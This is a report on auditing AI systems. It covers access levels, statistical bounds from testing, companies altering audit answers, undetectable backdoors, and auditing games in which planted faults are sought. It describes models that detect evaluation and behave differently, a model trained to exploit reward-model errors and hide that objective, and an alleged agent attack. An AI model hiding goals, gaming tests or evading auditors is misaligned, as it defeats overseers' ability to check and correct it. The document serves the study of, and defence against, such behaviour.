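# Auditing AI Systems by Staff, Outside Boards and Other AI: What It Can and Cannot Verify

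## Three ways to oversee an AI system, and what each can see

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, against a stated claim or standard, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Sometimes the organisation's own staff do the checking, which is called internal oversight. Outsiders also do it, either as external auditors, who examine the system and report on it, or as members of an advisory board, a standing group that advises the organisation but usually cannot force it to act. Increasingly, other AI systems test the system or read its records.

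Oversight of AI systems became urgent in 2026, as these systems began to act against outside parties. In November, California's attorney general was suing OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). By then, rule-makers were asking for outside checks without settling what these involve. For example, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining the word.

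### One refund agent and its examiners

A retailer might use an AI agent to handle refunds. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as write text. This one reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and then pays or refuses. Amazon Web Services already sells agents for this job, as PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The agent might pay a fraudster or turn away a customer with a good claim. It might also invent a refund rule. Courts and regulators now hold businesses responsible for such inventions, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

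The retailer's own staff see most of the daily business. They can read transcripts of what the agent was told, what it wrote and what it did. They can compare payments with orders, ask the colleague who wrote the agent's instructions what a sentence was meant to cover, and switch the agent off. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list internal teams as the group with the deepest technical access. This is true of a company that built its own model, but a retailer that rents one from a developer usually cannot look inside it, so its staff may know very little about the model. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also observe that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results.

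As far as the contract allows, an external auditor would re-judge a sample of past refund decisions under the written policy, send in invented complaints and interview staff. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. An auditor generates facts by sending invented complaints, and analyses evidence by reading the retailer's own test reports. Any mistakes in those reports carry over into the analysis. Buck also points out that some conclusions rest on private facts. If the auditor writes only that the refund process looked sound, readers cannot retrace the reasoning and must trust the auditor.

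The advisory board would probably never read a transcript. Its members would discuss whether an agent should refuse refunds without a person involved, or how it should treat customers who write poor English. They might see that the refund policy is unfair, which checking the agent against the policy would miss. But they depend on what management tells them, and would be unlikely to learn on their own that the agent had broken the policy for a week in March.

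An automated auditor is an AI system that devises tests, runs them on the model under audit (the target model) and reports what it finds. It could simulate thousands of customers overnight. A monitor, a related tool, reads an agent's activity during or after use and flags suspicious cases for staff. Some AI auditors work mainly from paperwork. The prototype in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) takes a description of a workplace agent, evidence of its settings, sample tasks and, if available, transcripts. It then lists what the agent depends on, classifies the risks and drafts advice for the person responsible. It does not prove that the agent works correctly, and it runs continuously only if someone connects it to a scheduler.

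An AI auditor may run on the same underlying model as the system it audits and share its blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) expresses this risk as a formula. If the auditor and the target each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 20%, both miss the fault 4% of the time if their errors are unrelated, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if they always fail together, in which case the auditor adds nothing. The formula does not give the correlation for any real pair of systems.

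Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three counts: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the target, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by an outside firm would score poorly if it relied on logs the retailer can edit.

### Audit, evaluation, monitoring and assurance

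Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people in the field often use these words interchangeably. The differences matter when someone has to decide how much to rely on a result.

Evaluation is the broadest of the four terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation operating it. Counting how often the refund agent pays out on 500 invented complaints is an evaluation, even if nobody has decided what count would be acceptable. They use verification to mean confirming that one specific claim is true, for instance that the agent cannot pay more than $200 without approval. An audit can use both, and it adds the standard and the reported conclusion.

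*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement, potentially continuous, made once a system is in at least partial working use. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people experience the system, whether it withstands attack, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. According to the paper, tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because a laboratory does not reproduce the variety of real use and a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The retailer's daily chart of refunds paid is an example of monitoring, and it may run for years without anyone drawing a conclusion from it.

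Assurance is broader than auditing. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems, and treats auditing as one specialism within it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw a sharper distinction, borrowed from accounting. In their scheme, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to establish what is wrong. Assurance also examines the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this auditing. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose audits that cover a company's decision-making and security as well as its models. A report called an audit may therefore cover only a system's outcomes, or also how the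 company built and runs it.

### Levels of access

What an examiner can establish depends heavily on what the operator and the model's developer let them see. The usual terms for this access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI.

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs, much as a customer can. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. But nobody can try every possible complaint, and if the agent refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model or a filter in front of it refused.

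Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to the words it might have written. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (measures of how small changes would alter the output). The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

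Casper and colleagues add a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers documents, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. For the refund agent, this access may matter more than the gradients. An auditor who wants to know whether a manager approved a payment has to check the payment log and ask the manager, because inspecting the model can't show it.

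Time also limits an examiner. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers propose three access levels: black-box access with minimal information (AL1), grey-box access with substantial information (AL2), and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). They accept that developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat the safeguards, but they think secure interfaces and confidentiality terms can probably contain the risk.

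An overseer may also be able to see a record without being able to rely on it. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that full access to a log does not help much if the company could have rewritten it beforehand. Even a genuine log can be misleading if it stopped recording halfway through the day.

### Five claims, from easier to harder

The easiest claim to support is that the system behaved in a certain way on certain tests. If an auditor sends an agent 500 complaints and it wrongly pays ten of them, the auditor can find those errors in the transcripts with only black-box access. The finding is limited to those complaints and that version of the agent. It also depends on the answers having been scored correctly, whether by a person or another AI model.

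The retailer would rather know how often the agent makes mistakes with real customers. To claim that it gets at most one refund decision in a hundred wrong, an auditor needs a fair sample of real cases and a way to tell which decisions were wrong. Customers whom the agent wrongly refused may give up, leaving no record of the error. Fraudsters will change their stories once they learn which ones work. Vadlamani and colleagues treat this as the statistical problem of estimating, with stated uncertainty, the risk that a live system breaks a set limit. They warn that without a clear definition of that limit, different analysts may reach conflicting conclusions from the same data.

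To check whether the company followed its stated procedure, auditors must examine what people did as well as what the software did. Suppose the retailer's policy requires a manager to approve every refund above $500. The log shows an approval each time, but some came two seconds after the request, and only an interview is likely to reveal whether the manager reads the cases. Compliance is also harder to establish because the company under audit produced most of the evidence. Even if the company follows its procedure exactly, the procedure can fail to catch bad refunds.

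The claim that a system has no hidden harmful behaviour covers every input, including those nobody has tried. If someone tampered with the training data so that the agent pays out on any complaint containing one odd phrase, ordinary test complaints would not reveal it, because they would not contain the phrase. Casper and colleagues judge black-box methods unreliable for finding such backdoors, and expect white-box tools to do better. A system that passes its tests may also behave differently in use, since Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

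The hardest claim to verify is that the system will stay safe after changes. The retailer may rewrite the agent's standing instructions, loosen a filter or let the agent issue store credit, all without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor can state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and arrange monitoring to detect when they are no longer met. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to expire automatically at that point, though they concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

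### The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence a finished audit justifies. The levels apply to audits of companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They differ from Charnock's access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives.

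| Level | Time and access | Example of a permitted conclusion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, internal documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this system | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
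| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains |

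At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor relies on direct evidence but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor progressively drops that assumption. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible for now. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the highest level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

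Of the five claims, AAL-1 mostly supports those about behaviour on tests, and AAL-2 can also support the claim that the company followed its procedure in the areas sampled. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 provides evidence about safety after changes. The levels are less suited to claims about hidden behaviour in a model. The sample conclusions for the top two levels concern training runs and computing power, where the worry is that the company is concealing something. But an honest company with complete records may still have a model with a backdoor it does not know about. White-box access helps an auditor look for such faults.

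The scheme does not cover companies that only use models built by others, such as the refund retailer. However, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, so the retailer still depends on the scheme.

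## Mathematical limits on what testing can prove

If an auditor sends the refund agent 3,000 complaints and finds no mistakes, simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how often the agent plausibly fails, but the result doesn't prove that it never fails. The limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the company answers them with the same system its customers get. If the company may cheat, or if someone has hidden a fault in the model, the auditor can establish much less.

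### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases and the tests are independent. The chance of passing all *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and use it for samples larger than about 30.

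For 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this calculation to language models. At ten million uses a day, a system with a 0.1% failure rate would average 10,000 failures daily.

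| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column shows what the tests fail to rule out, which may be far worse than what will happen. The same clean run is also compatible with an agent that never fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method for such intervals gives a lower bound of zero when testers observe no failures. Medical researchers apply the rule of three to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide, warns that detecting no adverse events does not show that a treatment is harmless. It advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

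For a given number of test prompts, a result with no failures is weaker evidence of safety when the failures being tested for are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers 520 prompts without a failure and compares two hypotheses about the model, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the result is about 14 times likelier under the safer hypothesis, which is substantial evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times likelier. In the second case, someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally probable would still give the worse one a probability of about 44%. After checking eight existing test suites, Kaur concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

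Better tests can partly make up for running fewer of them. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack works on 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. A single failed attempt is as informative as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. But if an attack works equally often on safe and unsafe models, a failed attempt gives no information about whether the model is safe, however high the attack's success rate.

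Testers can also learn more from each prompt by running it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even when most of its answers were harmless, and then extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This improves on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source.

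### When the tests do not resemble real use

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kind of case the auditor sampled. Suppose all 3,000 test complaints were in English, but one real customer in ten writes in another language. The tests don't cover that tenth, where the agent might fail every time. The bound on its overall failure rate is then about 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% that the tests seemed to show.

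Independence between tests matters just as much. An auditor might produce 3,000 complaints by rewording 30 originals 100 times each. If the agent handles all versions of a complaint alike, the auditor has in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is again about 10%. Scoring errors also loosen the bound. If the scorer misses half of all failures, 3,000 independent tests with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above 0.2%.

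Real users do not behave like a random sample either. Once fraudsters learn which stories work, a failure that is rare among ordinary complaints can become common. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. More tests of the same kind would shrink the calculated bound without correcting the mismatch between testing and real use, so the auditor would become more confident without good reason.

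### When the company can change its answers

A company that knows which questions come from the auditor can answer them differently from its customers' questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test and changed how the engine ran. They point out that an AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

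Mathematicians have mostly studied this problem through fairness audits, in which a company passes or fails based on a single number. That number is often the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the refund agent approves 60% of claims from one group of customers and 49% from another, the gap is 0.11. An auditor might set a limit of 0.10 and fail any company above it.

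*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers a company must alter to get under the limit. Changing one answer shifts the approval rate of that customer's group by one divided by the size of the group, so no single change can reduce the gap by more than 1/*n*<sub>min</sub>, where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of members of the smaller group in the audit. To bring a gap *d* down to a limit *ε*, the company must therefore alter at least (|*d*| − *ε*) × *n*<sub>min</sub> answers, rounded up.

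In their example, the auditor asks 400 questions, 200 about each group, and the company needs to hide an excess of 0.01. Since 0.01 × 200 = 2, the company only has to alter two answers. An uneven split makes the audit weaker still. If only 40 of the 400 questions were about the smaller group, altering one answer could hide the same excess.

An auditor can look for alterations by including check questions whose proper answers are already known. Outside workers may have labelled them, or the auditor may have put them to the company's public service beforehand. Suppose the company alters *m* of *n* answers, the audit contains *k* check questions, and each has a probability *q* of looking like any other question to the company. The chance that at least one check exposes the alteration is

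1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

With two altered answers in 400, five check questions and *q* = 0.8, the chance of catching an alteration is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%. Fifty check questions would raise it to 18%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 750, more than the whole audit contains. The rule of three applies again here, because an alteration that affects few answers takes many trials to find.

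The company could also answer honestly during the audit and switch models afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the company's models can produce any pattern of answers, no black-box strategy gives a better guarantee against this than random sampling, even one that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The answer about one customer places no restriction on the answer about the next, so the guarantee depends only on how many members of each group the auditor has covered.

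The proof assumes a finite set of possible inputs, yes-or-no decisions, and an auditor who knows which of two groups each input belongs to. It also assumes that the company must keep its answers to the audited questions the same, because the auditor could ask them again. Under these conditions, after an auditor has covered a tenth of each group, the possible gaps between the groups in the company's next model still span 1.8 of the 2 points between −1 and +1. The researchers extend the result to models that can fit any moderately sized audit set exactly while making few errors elsewhere, which they believe describes many large models in use.

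Random sampling can still estimate the gap of the model that answered the questions, but it cannot guarantee anything about a different model that the company swaps in later. This limit also depends on how flexible the model is. In experiments on three datasets, simple linear models left the company very little room to change the other answers on the two larger datasets, because a few answers largely determine the rest.

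Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company can widen the gap in approval rates between two groups by switching models after an audit. Suppose each group has 1,000 customers and the company approves half the claims in each, so the gap is zero. The auditor records 200 answers, which the company must keep. By the paper's formula, the company can still switch to a model with a gap of 0.8, even if the auditor chose the 200 answers that constrain it most. This worst case assumes the company can produce any pattern of other answers. In the paper's experiments with ordinary statistical models and neural networks, the gap grew less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the growth but did not eliminate it.

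### Backdoors that no test can find

Whoever trains a model may also plant a fault in it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications, and the model will pass. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it determine the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it. Applications altered in this way almost never occur by chance, so random checks miss them. The bank's 3/*n* bound on ordinary errors would still be correct, but it would not reveal the fault.

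"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that an auditor with black-box access and no key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a key can produce. An auditor who could find the backdoor by querying the model could also forge signatures.

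The second result is stronger but applies only to two training methods, a technique known as random Fourier features and a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer. With these methods, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. No efficient procedure can distinguish the tampered model from a clean one, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it does not establish the same for today's large language models. The two results rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors, whoever trained it, but neither is evidence that any particular model in use has one.

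How well a backdoor can be hidden depends partly on how it was inserted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who work only through the labels on training examples, which is how most backdoors in research on language models arise. If training on a set of labelled examples taught the model to recognise a trigger, then a defender with full access and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

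This helps auditors who already have examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an incident. An auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists has no such examples, and Kaneko's proof doesn't provide any.

### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue on broader grounds that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs matter, and the findings depend on those guesses. A model can pass a statistical test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the flaw. Asking the model to explain itself is not a reliable check either, because language models' explanations often fail to match how they reached their answers. When a black-box test does find a fault, it gives little indication of the cause.

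White-box access helps because the auditor can use gradients to search for failures instead of relying on chance to find them. The auditor can also alter the model's internal computations directly, which may expose faults that are hard to trigger with any input the auditor would think of.

Their example of flattery shows how internal evidence differs from test results. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't seem to do this. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state reveals if the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell the two apart from that state, the model has no basis for treating them differently, which is evidence about conversations the auditor never tried.

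Auditors can also learn from documents and data. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. A description of how the developer trained the model may suggest shortcuts to test for, and auditors can use the results of internal tests to avoid repeating work.

To limit the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's premises or through an interface that never releases the model's weights. Their case against relying on black-box tests is strong, and the proofs about manipulation and backdoors support it. It is less certain how much auditors gain in practice from white-box tools. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled the most thorough ones to large models. Experiments with planted faults test these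 tools directly. The second result of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that even full access cannot rule out every backdoor. Full access is also of little use if the company gives auditors a different model from the one its customers use.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose a procedure for concealing audit questions from a company that could cheat if it knew them. The auditor and the company first agree on a large pool of cases. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, which makes later changes detectable. The auditor then picks a random sample and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing to the company which ones were chosen.

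The researchers simulated a company trying to hide half of its gap. In an audit of a model that predicts reoffending, with race as the protected attribute, the company altered 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in a hidden one. With 50 check questions, the chance of exposing the company rose from 68% to 90%. The procedure helped much less when one group was small. In a dataset of social media posts, where the smaller language group made up 8% of the pool, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

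The gain in detection comes from the safety margin that the company needs when it cannot predict the sample. The larger pool does not itself improve detection, which depends on the share of answers altered, because a bigger pool dilutes the extra alterations. In the reoffending example, 39 alterations removed half the gap, while the figure of 156 corresponds to removing the whole gap in a pool twice the size. The theorem behind the procedure gives a number of alterations that would be enough to pass with a chosen probability, but does not prove that a company making fewer would fail.

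A clean result shows that the company committed to its answers before the sample was drawn and so did not tailor them to it. But the company could have altered answers throughout the pool, so customers may be getting different ones. The audit also misses any important kind of customer that the pool leaves out.

Secrecy can also limit what auditors find. Bucknall and colleagues cite Anthropic's comment, after an outside audit of one of its models, that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues think auditors could get much of the benefit of such help from more access and information, without revealing their questions.

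### Knowing the right answers in advance

An auditor who knows the correct decisions can check whether a company's answers are plausible as well as fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor with a private set of labelled cases. If the company's answers contain more errors than a competent model should make, the auditor suspects manipulation. The labels must stay private because, as the paper proves, a company that knows what the auditor regards as plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

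Companies can cheat even when the labels are private. In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census data, they could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, the amount a company could hide fell towards zero for the easy task of telling whether a person in a photograph is smiling, but not in the other three settings. When even good models make many mistakes, the auditor has to tolerate errors, and deliberate alterations can pass as ordinary mistakes. The method also can't detect cheating if the correct decisions are perfectly balanced between the groups, because faking balance then brings a company's answers closer to the correct ones.

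An auditor can conclude from a failed check that an honest, competent model would be unlikely to give those answers, but from a passed check only that such a model could have given them.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For instance, the company could prove that a model fixed in advance produced a set of answers, while keeping the model secret. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe systems that prove a decision tree was trained fairly, or that certify fairness on the data a live service receives. Such proofs are much firmer evidence than a company's word, but the company has to take part, and the calculations can take a lot of computing power.

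The proof also covers only the statement being proved. If the company proves that model A produced the audited answers, it may still serve its customers with model B, unless the live service supplies proofs too. A proof of demographic parity does not show that the decisions were correct. Bucknall and colleagues note that the two zero-knowledge auditing schemes they examined protect the company's secrets but let the company see the whole audit, including the auditor's questions.

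A customer could guard against some backdoors by requiring proof that the trainer ran an agreed procedure correctly, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. Their white-box backdoors enter through the random numbers used in training, so the customer would also have to supply those numbers or verify where they came from. This works when the customer specifies the procedure and only rents computing power, but it is much harder when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise and does not know what the procedure should be.

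Another approach is to run the audit in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or changing what happens inside. The company could load its model, the auditor could load its questions, and each would receive only the agreed results. The auditor would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company. Bucknall and colleagues describe one demonstration of such an audit, which could run only standard benchmark tests and required the company to disclose the model's architecture, but not its weights.

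An enclave can show that a certain model gave certain answers, but not that customers get the same model. As a first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, so that auditors and users can check whether their versions match. But a company could attach the same identifier to two different models, and the researchers expect cryptographic guarantees against this only in the longer term.

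## Experiments in which auditors search for a planted fault

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a fault by planting the fault themselves. In an auditing game, a red team trains a fault into a model. A blue team then examines the model without being told what the fault is and reports what it finds, and the red team scores the report. Audits of deployed systems, such as an AI agent that handles refunds, can't be scored this way because nobody has a complete list of the systems' faults.

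An experiment's design affects how well auditors score. If every model contains a fault, the researchers can count misses but not false alarms, and an auditor who reports a fault in every model will look perfect. The task is also easier if auditors know that something is wrong, can submit many guesses or can read the training data.

Keeping the answer secret takes extra care when the auditor is an AI system that can run code. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws that researchers had planted in medical prediction models. It could query each model through a calculator but could not open any files. The researchers checked beforehand that all 32 models replied in the same form with and without the flaw. They also logged every query and read those in which the auditor tried to look inside the tool.

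### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game whose design several later games follow. Developers train chatbots partly with reward models, which are AI models that score the chatbots' answers. The red team made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The red team also trained it not to reveal this objective.

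Four blue teams investigated the model, with differing access to it and to its training data. After the teams had done some open-ended work, the red team showed each one an odd behaviour and asked what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause. Three teams answered correctly. Each had found a small set of training documents that described the reward-model errors, which let them read off the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

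A researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and browsed the active features. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for the same sentence worked equally well, so the researcher could have found the documents without seeing inside the model.

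The autoencoder did help when the researchers started from an odd recipe, for a chocolate omelette. Searching the training data for chocolate omelettes turned up only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need data and documents as well as the model, but it is weak evidence. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, even before accounting for the differences in access. Anthropic also cautions that auditors of real models can't expect a small part of the training data to explain everything wrong with them.

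### Replacing the teams with agents

Human auditors cannot repeat an experiment once they know which fault was planted, and expert auditors are scarce, so in July 2025 Anthropic tested three AI agents that do different parts of an auditor's work.

An investigator agent played the hidden-objective game with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its internals. It won in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Both rates may be lower on new cases, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

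A second agent writes and runs an evaluation to measure how often a model displays a behaviour that a researcher has named. In 88% of runs, the evaluation distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. This is easier than open-ended auditing because someone has already decided what to look for. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which a person testing by hand is also most likely to miss.

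The third agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. Anthropic had built this agent for its pre-release audit of Claude 4, and some of the agent's findings appeared in the system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests done on a model.

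### AuditBench

An auditing game with one model cannot show whether a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta has published for anyone to download. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the subject or the user, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, inventing citations on AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

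The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), then submitted ten guesses. A judge model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers tested plain chat and 12 other configurations that each added one tool. They ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on every target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

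| Tool added to plain chat | What the tool does | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sets instructions and talks to the target | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues raw text outside the chat format; the helper writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
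| Prefilling, with a helper model | The agent or helper fixes the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | The agent has to think of every input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of test conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, held with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the target's internal activity to push its answers towards honesty | 22.3% |

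Plain chat was enough to find behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. Tools helped most when the behaviour depended on a particular user or subject. With plain chat, the agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. When user sampling made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target produced fictional users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff of different AI companies. With the helper model, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

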